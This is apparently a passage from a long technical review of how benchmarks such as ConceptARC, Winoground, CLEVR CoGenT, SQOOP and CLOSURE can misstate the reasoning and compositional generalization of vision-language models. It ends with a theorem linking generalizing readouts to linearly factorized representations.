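*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) checks whether models state the rule that a puzzle's designers intended. Performance is what you observe, such as a score, and competence is the ability that the score is supposed to measure.

The puzzles come from ConceptARC, a simpler benchmark based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid from before a change and one from after it. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

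Beger and colleagues tested three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models got the grids either as images or as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour. They had one attempt, and a grid counted as correct only if every cell was right. The human results come from an earlier study in which people saw images and drew their answers. For all the model scores below, the models used a medium amount of reasoning.

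| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

You'd conclude that o3 is slightly better than people at this kind of reasoning if you looked only at text, but that it can hardly do it at all if you looked only at images. The answer format also affects measured accuracy. Claude's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when Beger and colleagues accepted grids with the right contents in the wrong format.

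The models also had to state their rule, and the researchers sorted the rules into three grades. Take a puzzle in which the top and bottom objects disappear:

- A correct-intended rule uses the designers' idea. Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions.
- A correct-unintended rule fits the examples for another reason. Gemini's was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. The colour numbers are arbitrary, so this works by coincidence.
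- An incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. o3's was to remove all the smallest objects.

Four annotators independently graded the same 192 rules and agreed 85% of the time on average. The next table shows the share of each grade when the models could use Python. In each cell, the first number is the percentage among correct grids and the second is the percentage among wrong ones.

| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
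|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 72.7 / 9.4 | 20.9 / 52.1 | 6.3 / 35.9 | 0.0 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3 / 29.6 | 9.5 / 20.8 | 9.1 / 36.1 | 1.1 / 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4 / 5.8 | 19.7 / 25.3 | 7.9 / 65.3 | 0.0 / 3.7 |
| o3, images | 70.0 / 27.6 | 19.3 / 18.2 | 10.7 / 45.9 | 0.0 / 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 57.6 / 11.2 | 6.1 / 2.7 | 33.3 / 71.4 | 3.0 / 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 78.6 / 20.1 | 3.6 / 5.8 | 17.9 / 71.2 | 0.0 / 2.9 |
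| People | 74.0 / – | 3.2 / – | 4.1 / – | 18.8 / – |

When given tasks as text, o3 stated an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids. Beger and colleagues compare this with 7% for people, but nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to grade. Excluding those raises the human figure to 9%, still far below o3's.

An incorrect rule can produce a correct grid by luck. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, the answer was always a line along the top or down the right side, so a model using an incorrect rule would be right about half the time.

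You can combine the grades with the accuracy figures to compare how often a model got the grid right and how often it stated the intended rule across all 480 tasks.

| | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |
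| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |

On text inputs, accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule. Claude's accuracy nearly matches how often it found the intended rule, because it found the rule for many grids that it then got wrong. Although o3's accuracy was 20 points higher than Claude's, the two models stated the intended rule equally often.

On images, accuracy understates what all three models can do. They often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or mixed up colours. Python helped o3 by letting it measure the image with vision software. A correct grid needs good perception, the right rule and careful execution, so a failure in any one of them can hide success in the others. Poor perception held back Yi and colleagues' system on GQA in the same way.

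Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid that came with it, and it did in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the format. The rules were therefore related to the answers, but a match doesn't show that the model used the rule to find its answer. Many different rules produce the same grid, and a model could also find the grid first and then write a rule to fit it.

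A model's rules also vary between attempts. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 tasks three times, a model's rule got the same grade in all three runs only about 55% of the time, though the overall percentages were stable. A single rule is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually solves that task.

A better test would change the puzzle so that the intended and unintended rules lead to different answers. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues gave the newer GPT-5.2 the original ARC puzzles, but replaced the numbers that represent colours with symbols such as "?" and "#", which have no numerical order. The model's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made the model too dependent on the usual numbers. The symbols might also be harder for the model to read. Its stated rules could help distinguish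 these explanations.

An unintended rule isn't a mistake, and it can involve several steps. Some of the models' rules were elaborate procedures on rows and neighbouring cells, while people described the same tasks in terms of objects. These models may well have combined simple operations, but not the ones the designers had in mind. People might do the same if they were given tables of numbers instead of pictures, but nobody has tested this on ConceptARC, according to Beger and colleagues.

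AI companies now routinely report accuracy on ARC and its successors when they present a new model. Those scores only measure whether the final grids are correct. Beger and colleagues didn't grade rules from models newer than these three, and you'd need to grade those rules to know whether the proportion of unintended ones has changed.

### How a scoring rule can hide an ability

A benchmark can also understate what a model does by the way it turns comparisons into a score. Each item in Winoground, a dataset from 2022, has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The model gives every picture-caption pair a number for how well they fit. These made-up numbers show what can happen:

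| | "mug in some grass" | "grass in a mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a mug in grass | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Picture of grass in a mug | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The usual metric, GroupScore, gives a point only if each picture scores highest with its own caption and each caption scores highest with its own picture. Each correct pair (0.80 and 0.65) must therefore score higher than both wrong pairs (0.70 and 0.60). Because 0.65 is less than 0.70, the model gets no point.

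*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) proposes a metric called GroupMatch. For a group of two images and two captions, it compares the total similarity scores of the two possible pairings. For example, if the correct pairing totals 1.45 and the wrong one 1.30, the model is marked correct.

The two metrics have different chance levels. Four random scores can come in 24 orders, and the two correct pairs have the two highest scores in 4 of them, so random scores pass GroupScore 1 time in 6. They pass GroupMatch 1 time in 2, because either pairing is equally likely to have the larger sum.

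In the example, the first picture gets higher numbers with both captions, perhaps because it's a clearer photograph. GroupMatch cancels this out, since each sum contains one number from each picture. GroupScore doesn't, so a model whose numbers depend mostly on the picture will nearly always fail. Such a model can score below chance even if it has some sensitivity to word order.

Zhu and colleagues then added a training method, also called Test-Time Matching. The model pairs up the test items and trains on the pairings it is most confident about, then repeats this with a lower confidence threshold. The method doesn't use the correct answers, but it does train the model on the test items.

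| Winoground | GroupScore | GroupMatch | GroupMatch after training on test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 16.7 | 50.0 | – |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.3 | 60.0 | 65.4 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.3 | 67.0 | 72.5 |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.0 | 69.5 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8 | 91.4 | – |

The score of SigLIP-B16, a model similar to CLIP, rises about 62 points, from 10.3 to 72.5. Changing the metric accounts for 57 of those points and training for only 5.5. The new metric doesn't alter the model, and it raises the chance level by 33 points, more than half of the total rise. But SigLIP's score of 67 under the new metric, before the training, is still well above the chance level of 50. With 400 items, random scores would typically vary by about 2.5 points, so SigLIP does have some ability that GroupScore did not show.

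The gain from training is different because it describes a new model that was trained on the test. On benchmarks with one picture and several captions, such as SugarCrepe, the two metrics are identical, so any gain must come from training. Zhu and colleagues found gains on these benchmarks too, including a relative improvement of up to 85.7% on WhatsUp. These results show that a model can improve without being given correct answers, but they don't measure what it could do before that training.

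Zhu and colleagues also describe GPT-4.1 as the first model to beat the human score of 85.5 on Winoground. This compares different metrics, since the human figure is a GroupScore and GPT-4.1's 91.4 is a GroupMatch score. They point out that a GroupMatch score can be converted into a GroupScore by training the model on its own pairings until its scores agree with them. The conversion is mathematically valid, but people were never scored under the easier GroupMatch rule.

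A low score under either metric can have causes unrelated to word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 400 items and found only 171 that test composition without an added difficulty or a shortcut. In others, a crucial detail is tiny or blurred, the wording is strange, or the answer depends on knowledge such as which animals are cold-blooded. Some captions fit both pictures, so even a perfect judge who saw one image-caption pair at a time could fail. CLIP's GroupScore was zero on the 38 items with hard-to-see details. Such details don't explain all its failures, though, because it beat chance on all of Winoground's measures only for items that don't require composition, such as those with idioms.

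Diwan and colleagues also tested whether models could find the right caption for each picture among all 800 in the dataset. CLIP ranked it in the top ten 78% of the time, but LXMERT did so only 16% of the time. LXMERT usually couldn't match captions to scenes, so its low Winoground score is weak evidence about whether it can use word order.

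## What accuracy on held-out combinations adds

The lookup table and the eight detectors differed only on colour and shape pairs that were missing from the training data. To test for this difference, researchers can list the parts that combine, keep every part in the training data, remove some of the combinations, and then ask about the missing ones.

### Familiar shapes in new colours

CLEVR came with a test of this kind, the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT). In its training pictures, cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test pictures, the two shapes swap colours. Spheres come in all eight colours in both sets. Training therefore includes every colour and every shape, but only 16 of the 24 pairs of colour and shape.

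The strongest network that Johnson and colleagues tested in 2016 named the colours of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time with the training colours, but 51% after the swap. Its accuracy on the colours of spheres stayed about the same. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell less, from 90% to 81%. Johnson and colleagues concluded that networks learn strong biases about the colours of objects and can't overcome them when the colours change.

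A network that could only output familiar pairs would get nearly every swapped colour wrong, so 51% accuracy suggests that this network separated colour from shape to some extent. Its errors could come from memorised pairs. They could also come from a skewed prior, like that of the Bayesian network Lepori and colleagues describe, because no cube in training was red.

Errors in recognising objects can also cause a large drop in accuracy. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (2022), Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues report that the system of Yi and colleagues, which runs Python code on a list of objects, scores 99.8% with the training colours and 63.9% with the swapped ones. A standard transformer drops less, from 97.5% to 78.9%. The code counts red cubes in the same way as blue ones, so the errors probably come from the network that fills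 in the list of objects. The choice of modules seems to matter less. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021), three versions of a module network scored between 72.7% and 77.3% on the swapped colours.

### Letters with new partners

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) kept the pictures as similar as possible and changed only which words appear together in a question. Its benchmark, SQOOP, uses small pictures of five scattered letters and digits. Each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another, such as whether an A is left of a B. The 36 characters and four relations give 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

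Both characters always appear in the picture, so a network can't answer by checking whether they are there. The picture also contains other characters that would make the answer "yes" if they replaced the A or the B. The network has to find the A and the B and compare their positions.

The difficulty depends on how many partners each character has in training. With one partner, every training question that starts with A might end with B. Training then covers only 36 × 4 = 144 questions, and the test uses the other 4,896. Every version has a million training examples, so adding partners makes the questions more varied without adding data.

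Bahdanau and colleagues built networks with three modules, one for each of the two characters, A and B, and one for the relation, and connected them in two ways. In a tree, the modules for A and B each process the picture, and the relation module combines their outputs. In a chain, the module for A passes its output to the module for B, which passes its output to the relation module. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out questions, where guessing would get 50%.

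| Network | 1 partner | 2 partners | 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules in a fixed tree | close to 100% | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| Tree that learns which word each module gets | 72.8% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| MAC | 86.3% | 90.8% | 99.5% |
| FiLM | 65.3% | – | – |

With one partner, the chain barely beat guessing, and it still failed with 18. It had little trouble when training covered every question. The chain had the same modules as the tree, so having one module per word isn't enough to generalize to held-out combinations. When each module in the chain also received the picture, accuracy rose to about the level of the monolithic networks.

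MAC and FiLM both scored above 99% when training covered all 35 partners. With 18 partners, they did nearly as well as the tree-structured network, but some runs still got about 2% of questions wrong, which Bahdanau and colleagues count as a failure on such simple questions.

MAC's accuracy with one partner also varied widely between runs, which the average doesn't show. Three of the 15 runs scored about 99.5%. In these, one of MAC's repeated steps focused on the first character in the question and another focused on the second. All 15 runs used the same design and the same kind of training data, so you couldn't tell from the architecture which ones would generalize. You could tell from their accuracy on the held-out questions, and the runs that generalized also processed the question differently from the others.

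Training doesn't reliably find the better layout. Bahdanau and colleagues let a network learn whether to use the tree or the chain. With one partner and one type of module, a network that started with a 90% probability of using the tree kept it and scored 99.8%. One that started at 10% ended up using the chain and scored 68.1%. Both layouts can fit the training questions, so answering them correctly does little to move the network from one layout to the other.

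### Familiar phrases in new questions

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) uses CLEVR's pictures with new questions. Some CLEVR questions contain matching phrases, which identify an object by a property it shares with another, such as "another cube that is the same size as the brown cube". Other CLEVR questions compare two objects, but identify them only by name or position. CLOSURE combines the two, for example by asking whether the cube that is the same size as the brown cube is also the same colour as the sphere. Each of its seven tests puts a matching phrase somewhere that CLEVR never does.

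The table gives accuracy on three of the seven tests and the average over all seven. In the "or" test, networks count objects that meet either of two descriptions. In the "and" test, they report a property of an object that meets two conditions. The networks had trained only on CLEVR, where models of these kinds typically score 97% to 99%.

| Network | Comparison | "Or" | "And" | Average of seven |
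|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 66.2% | 34.4% | 41.4% | 56.9% |
| MAC | 65.3% | 75.2% | 63.7% | 73.8% |
| Yi and colleagues | 96.1% | 69.5% | 33.3% | 77.2% |
| Modules from 2017 | 89.2% | 34.1% | 37.6% | 64.5% |
| … with correct programs | 90.7% | 44.8% | 64.9% | 73.8% |
| New modules | 95.3% | 64.9% | 32.5% | 75.6% |
| … with correct programs | 98.5% | 91.5% | 86.3% | 94.4% |

The comparison questions have yes/no answers, so FiLM and MAC were closer to guessing than to their usual accuracy.

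Yi and colleagues' system failed on these tests for a different reason than on CoGenT. The pictures hadn't changed and its code could still carry out the steps, but the network that translates questions into programs often produced the wrong one. After further training that included 36 examples from each test with their programs, the system scored 100% on all seven.

The 2017 modules had trouble even with correct programs. They pass each other grids of numbers, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that passing so much information made the modules harder to rearrange. Their new modules pass a single vector instead, which raised average accuracy with correct programs from 73.8% to 94.4%. This fits Béna and Goodman's finding that modules specialize more when little information passes between them.

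MAC's average accuracy also rose with the extra examples, from 73.8% to 90.2%, although there were only 252 of them across all seven tests. A high score on CLOSURE is therefore much weaker evidence of composition if a network has seen even a few questions of each kind.

### What the successful designs have in common

Yamada and colleagues built a module network in which each module is a small stack of transformer layers. Their comparison covers both kinds of held-out combination:

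| Network | CoGenT, training colours | CoGenT, swapped colours | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 97.5% | 78.9% | 97.4% | 57.4% |
| Standard transformer with the program | 97.4% | 81.7% | 97.1% | 64.5% |
| Transformer modules in a tree | 98.0% | 80.1% | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| New modules from the CLOSURE study | 98.0% | 73.2% | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| Yi and colleagues | 99.8% | 63.9% | 99.8% | 76.4% |
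| MDETR | 99.7% | 76.2% | 99.7% | 53.3% |

These networks are all within three points of each other on CLEVR but up to 42 points apart on CLOSURE. The transformer modules scored 38 points higher than a standard transformer, but they also received correct programs. They still scored 31 points higher than a standard transformer that got the same programs, which is a fairer comparison.

The modules made little difference on the swapped colours. Yamada and colleagues expected this, because their modules and their standard transformers get visual features from the same network, and earlier work had found that the network extracting those features matters most for new combinations of colour and shape. A survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, describes CoGenT as a test of systematic generalization. Bahdanau and colleagues describe it as a test of how well a network handles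 a change in the pictures, and their description fits these results better.

Yamada and colleagues then asked whether the gain on CLOSURE came from arranging modules differently for each question (composition) or from giving each module its own operations (specialization). To separate these, they changed how a network assigns operations to modules. All four versions ran the modules one after another:

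| How the network chooses a module | Modules | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module for each operation | 26 | 98.0% | 90.9% |
| One for each group of similar operations | 12 | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| One for each random group of operations | 12 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| By position in the program, whatever the operation | 12 | 92.2% | 68.4% |

In the last version, the first module always performs the first step, whether that step is filtering or something else. The network's length still varies with the question, but no module is tied to a particular operation. This version did only slightly better on CLOSURE than the standard transformer with the program. Its lower CLEVR score suggests that it was also harder to train, which may explain some of the gap.

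Grouping operations at random worked almost as well as grouping similar ones. It seems to matter that the same weights always handle a given operation, but not whether they also handle unrelated ones. These results don't measure whether each module returns the right objects, which Yamada and colleagues judge by looking at attention maps.

The advantage was much smaller on photographs. On 200 new questions based on GQA, the transformer modules scored 53.7% and the standard transformer with the program scored 52.2%. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

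A network can also do well on CLOSURE without being given programs. Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, trained a network only on questions and answers, and it scored 96.1%. For every phrase in a question, it computes a vector for the meaning and a probability that the phrase refers to each object in the picture. It builds longer phrases from shorter ones. "Large red cube" could combine "large" with "red cube", or "large red" with "cube", so the network computes a vector for each option and mixes them:

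vector for "large red cube" = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

The shares α add up to 1, and training determines them. If one share is close to 1, the network in effect uses a single division of the phrase. To find the objects the phrase refers to, it mixes four operations: keeping the objects from one part, taking the objects common to both parts, taking the objects in either part, and making a more general visual comparison.

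Bogin and colleagues' network computes the vector for a phrase without using the rest of the question, so "red cube" gets the same vector wherever it appears. This builds in something close to the localism that Hupkes and colleagues test for. The NLVR2 modules could use information from the whole sentence because their word vectors already contained it, and this design removes that opportunity. Bogin and colleagues report that their network beat strong baselines by 24 points on CLOSURE. On a separate test with arithmetic expressions, it scored 98.4% on new combinations, compared with 2.9% for a transformer.

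Every network that scored above 90% on CLOSURE without extra examples had built-in limits on how information passes between steps, while the monolithic networks scored between 53% and 74%. For a network trained only on CLEVR, a high CLOSURE score is therefore much better evidence of separate steps than a high CLEVR score. But this comparison covers only a few designs, and some of their creators had CLOSURE in mind when they designed them. A low score is less informative, because the system of Yi and colleagues works in explicit steps and was still far less accurate on CLOSURE than on CLEVR.

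### When the ranking reverses

The choice of test can determine which kind of network looks more compositional. Zhu, Thomason and Jia (2022), in *Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems*, compared monolithic transformers with a neuro-symbolic system. Like Yi and colleagues' system, it runs a program on a description of the picture, in this case a scene graph. Some of their tests use COVR, a dataset in which each question is about several photographs. Each arrow runs from accuracy on familiar questions to accuracy on new ones.

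| Change | Monolithic transformer | Neuro-symbolic system |
|---|---|---|
| Different object in a GQA question | 83.9% → 66.5% (LXMERT) | 74.3% → 74.1% |
| Unrelated pictures added, yes/no questions | 72.1% → 52.5% (VisualBERT) | 70.9% → 70.8% |
| New combination of counting and attributes | 62.6% → 58.7% (VisualBERT) | 72.4% → 70.9% |
| New question pattern, choosing between two objects | 62.6% → 1.6% (VisualBERT) | 62.0% → 46.2% |
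| From GQA to VQA, yes/no questions | 90.6% → 86.4% (LXMERT) | 78.6% → 52.0% |
| From GQA to VQA, open questions | 81.8% → 78.7% (LXMERT) | 60.1% → 8.3% |

In the test with unrelated pictures, the researchers asked the same question once for each original picture, each time surrounding that picture with irrelevant ones, and then combined the answers. VisualBERT answered "no" 93% of the time on the yes/no questions. It had apparently learned that "no" is more likely when there are more irrelevant pictures.

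The neuro-symbolic system lost less accuracy than the transformers on most of these tests, but did far worse on VQA. Zhu and colleagues checked 40 of its VQA programs by hand and found that more than three quarters were correct. Most of the failures came from the scene graphs. A program might look for a "mattress" that the graph listed as a "bed" and return an error. About 80% of the VQA programs named an object missing from the graph, compared with about 4% to 5% for GQA.

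Better vision would also improve accuracy on the held-out combinations. When the system ran the programs on correct scene graphs, its accuracy on the new questions about counting and attributes rose from 70.9% to 99.1%, so nearly all its errors on those questions came from misreading the pictures.

The definition of a part also affected the results. With COVR's original programs, the system scored 0% on all three tests with new question patterns. One of these patterns needed an operation called `choose_name`, which never appeared in training. Zhu and colleagues did some of the decomposition for the system by splitting this into the operation `choose` and the argument `name`, so that both parts were familiar. This and similar changes to other operations raised accuracy on the three tests to between 24.9% and 46.2%.

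VisualBERT did better on one new pattern, with 71.2% against 44.8%. This pattern includes questions such as "Do all cats that are on a floor have the same color?" Training had similar questions about whether two particular animals were the same colour, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the resemblance helped VisualBERT. If so, its success on this pattern isn't good evidence that it combined separate parts.

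### When pretraining may include the test combinations

A combination is held out only if the network hasn't seen it in any of its training data. You can check this for a network trained from scratch on CLEVR, but it is much harder for one pre-trained on text and pictures from the web.

Researchers have studied this problem more closely in language. In COGS, a benchmark for translating sentences into logical formulas, a word such as "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, as in "the hedgehog ate the cake". The test uses it as an object, as in "Emma liked the hedgehog". But the web text used to pre-train a model almost certainly includes "hedgehog" as an object. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced such words with ones absent from pretraining. Accuracy dropped sharply for pre-trained models but not for models without pretraining.

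This replicated an earlier experiment on COGS, in which accuracy on the held-out uses fell from 83% to between 64% and 69% after the researchers replaced the words with invented strings such as "bahufowu". But accuracy also fell on familiar uses, from 97% to between 70% and 78% in new sentences where "bahufowu" was still a subject. Much of the loss may therefore come from the difficulty of learning strange words, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much the model had relied on seeing the combinations before.

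Pretraining can improve accuracy on held-out combinations without exposing a model to them. Orhan (2021) found in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* that models pretrained only on non-English text, or only on computer code, did significantly better on COGS and SCAN than models trained from scratch. Both benchmarks are in English, so the improvement is unlikely to come from having seen the test phrases before.

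The scores also don't show why visual pretraining helps. Yamada and colleagues fed features from an object detector, trained on a large set of annotated photographs, into their standard transformer. This raised its accuracy by 8.6 points on the swapped colours, to 87.5%, but by only 4.7 points on CLOSURE, to 62.1%. The photographs may have included red boxes and other held-out combinations, or they may have made the detector better at recognising colours in general.

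Memorised examples can't explain a model's low score on supposedly new combinations, even if the model may have seen those combinations in training. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) used this reasoning for models that handle several kinds of input. It couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test combinations during pretraining, so it compared a random split of the data with a held-out one. The models did much better on the random split, which suggests that the new combinations were still difficult for them.

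A network may also fail on held-out combinations because the test is flawed. Suppose a network sees the invented word "dax" only in questions about red cubes. The word could mean "red", "cube" or "red cube", and a network that gets a question about a red ball wrong may have learned a different meaning from the one the designers intended. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that a COGS task on which current models make no progress has a similar flaw, because its training data leave the right answer ambiguous or even contradict it. They think pretraining can remove the ambiguity without invalidating the test.

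Other failures in language had equally mundane causes. *ReCOGS* traces poor results on COGS to incidental details of the formulas that models had to write. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) made simple changes to the training data that brought standard networks to nearly perfect accuracy on SCAN's test of a word learned in isolation.

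### More data or more varied data

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) examines whether enough data would eliminate these failures, varying the amount and the diversity of training data separately. Each picture has two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each. Every value appears in k combinations during training, so a network sees n × k of the n² combinations. With n = 10 and k = 2, it trains on 20 combinations and is tested on the other 80.

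Accuracy on new combinations improved when training included more property values or more combinations, but not when it only added more pictures of the same combinations. Similarly, MAC's accuracy on SQOOP improved when each object appeared with more partners in training, even though the number of training examples stayed at a million. Uselis and colleagues also found that networks learned to represent a combination as a sum of one vector per property only when training was highly diverse.

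They made conditions as favourable as possible, even choosing the best version of each network by its score on the test combinations. The networks still did poorly when diversity was low, and replacing their standard image network with a transformer didn't help.

Web-scale datasets cover combinations very unevenly. Uselis and colleagues counted pairs of adjectives and nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pictures with captions, and found that most pairs never occur. Plausible combinations such as "melted apple" are rare or missing. A bigger collection would probably include more pairs as well as more pictures of common ones, so scale could still help. The experiments suggest that the gains would come mainly from the added variety.

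Uselis and colleagues also tested CLIP and several other pre-trained image networks. They trained small classifiers on the networks' features for some combinations and tested the classifiers on others. The classifiers did better than chance but made many errors, even though the networks may have seen some of the test combinations during pretraining.

These networks only encode pictures. A current vision-language model also has a language model that can reason about the encoder's output, so its accuracy on new combinations could be different. To measure that accuracy, researchers would need to know which combinations were missing from the model's training data, which AI companies rarely publish. Researchers could instead use invented shapes with invented names, but they would also have to test those shapes in familiar settings to check that the model can recognise them at all.

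## When generalization implies structure in the representations

Even high accuracy on held-out combinations doesn't show what a network's representations are like, because a network can reach it in more than one way. However, Uselis and colleagues proved in 2026 that, under certain conditions, each representation must be a sum of one vector per concept if simple readouts of the network's activity generalize well enough. This is the best case for inferring inner structure from behaviour, but how much it helps in interpreting a benchmark score depends on those conditions.

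### What the readouts have to do

A concept here is a property, such as colour, with a fixed list of values. With k concepts and n values each, the concept space is the set of all nᵏ combinations. A fixed encoder turns each picture into a vector. For each concept, a linear readout scores every value and picks the highest-scoring one.

CLIP can label pictures in this way. It turns the text "a photo of a cat" into a set of weights, and the same weights have to work for cats on sofas and cats on the moon.

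Researchers train the readouts on only some of the combinations, and a rule specifies which sets of combinations are valid for training. Uselis and colleagues state three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination, there is some vector that the readouts would classify as that combination.
- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any valid set classify all nᵏ combinations correctly.
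- **Stability:** readouts trained on different valid sets give every picture the same probabilities.

Divisibility follows from transferability, and it sets a minimum size for the vectors. Three yes/no concepts have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so vectors of two numbers can't separate all eight. In general, k concepts need vectors of at least k numbers, however many values each concept has.

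A readout is stable only if its probabilities, as well as its answers, stay similar across training sets. If it gives "cat" a probability of 90% after training on one set and 60% after training on another, it is not stable, even though it is right both times.

### Four points on a plane

The smallest case has two concepts with two values each. Suppose the encoder places a red cube at (0, 0), a blue cube at (1, 0) and a red ball at (0, 1). You train the readouts on these three objects and hold out the blue ball.

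Gradient descent moves the readout towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. For colour, this boundary lies halfway between the blue cube and the red cube, so the rule is "blue if x > ½". For shape, the rule is "ball if y > ½".

Both rules classify the blue ball correctly if the encoder places it at (1, 1), completing a square, but they label it a red cube if the encoder places it at (−1, −1). The three training objects are in the same places either way, so the readouts' accuracy on them can't distinguish the two cases.

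Now suppose the blue ball is at (−1, −1) and you train the readouts on all four objects. The rules become "blue if x − 2y > ½" and "ball if y − 2x > ½":

| Object | Position | x − 2y | y − 2x | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Red cube |
| Blue cube | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | Blue cube |
| Red ball | (0, 1) | −2 | 1 | Red ball |
| Blue ball | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | Blue ball |

The readouts are now perfect, although the representation has no consistent direction for "blue". Changing red to blue adds (1, 0) to a cube but (−1, −2) to a ball. In the square, it adds (1, 0) to both.

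When a probe has trained on every combination of colour and shape, 100% accuracy shows that both are easy to read from the representation, but not that the representation is made of reusable parts. Testing for reusable parts requires leaving some combinations out of the probe's training and checking whether it is still accurate on them. This applies even if the network itself was trained on every combination.

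### The theorem and the idea of its proof

Proposition 1 of Uselis and colleagues covers concepts with two values and linear readouts trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. It allows either of two rules for valid training sets:

- Any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is one more than half of them.
- Any set of k + 1 combinations made up of an anchor and the k combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept.

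With two concepts, both rules allow any three of the four objects. If the three requirements hold, the representation z of a combination with values c₁, …, cₖ is:

z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + uₖ(cₖ)

In this linear factorization, each u is a vector for one value of one concept, such as "blue". The theorem also shows that changes in different concepts are orthogonal, so the change from red to blue is at right angles to the change from cube to ball.

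The proof starts with an object that is alone in its class. If the training set contains a red cube, a blue cube and a red ball, the blue cube is the only blue object, so it must lie at the edge of the gap between the classes. You can scale the readout so that objects at the blue edge score +1 and objects at the red edge score −1. Every object is the only one of its colour in some valid training set, and stability keeps the readout the same for all these sets. Every blue object therefore scores exactly +1 and every red object exactly −1, whatever its shape.

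The boundary with the widest gap crosses the shortest line between the two classes at a right angle. Uselis and colleagues show that this line has to join two objects that differ only in colour, because otherwise the scores for the other concepts would contradict each other. The line from the red cube to the blue cube therefore has the same length and direction as the line from the red ball to the blue ball, so one "blue" vector works for both shapes. Changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged, so it has to move the object parallel to the colour boundary, at a right angle to the "blue" vector.

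The converse also holds in this setting. If a representation is linearly factorized and its concepts are orthogonal, readouts trained on any valid set will meet all three requirements.

Transferability alone doesn't guarantee an exact sum. Suppose the blue ball is at (1.2, 1). Whichever object you leave out, readouts trained on the other three classify it correctly. But the colour boundary is at x = 0.5 when you leave out the blue ball and at x = 0.6 when you leave out the blue cube, so stability fails. If you move the blue ball further, to (1.5, 1), transferability fails too, because readouts trained without the red ball classify the red ball as a cube. In this example, perfect accuracy on held-out objects requires the blue ball to be fairly close to the corner of the square, and stability requires it to be exactly at the corner.

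### How closely pre-trained networks fit

Uselis and colleagues measured linear factorization in CLIP, SigLIP and the DINO family of image networks, which learns from pictures without captions. They used three datasets whose pictures cover every combination of a few properties. One of them, dSprites, shows 3 simple shapes in 10 colours, 6 sizes, 10 orientations and 10 × 10 positions, which makes 180,000 combinations. If a network's representations were perfectly factorized, you could reconstruct all of them from 49 vectors.

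To estimate the vector for "blue", the researchers average the representations of all blue pictures, after subtracting the overall average. They then add up the vectors for each picture's properties and compare the sum with the picture's actual representation:

R² = 1 − (total squared error of the sums) / (total squared distance from the average)

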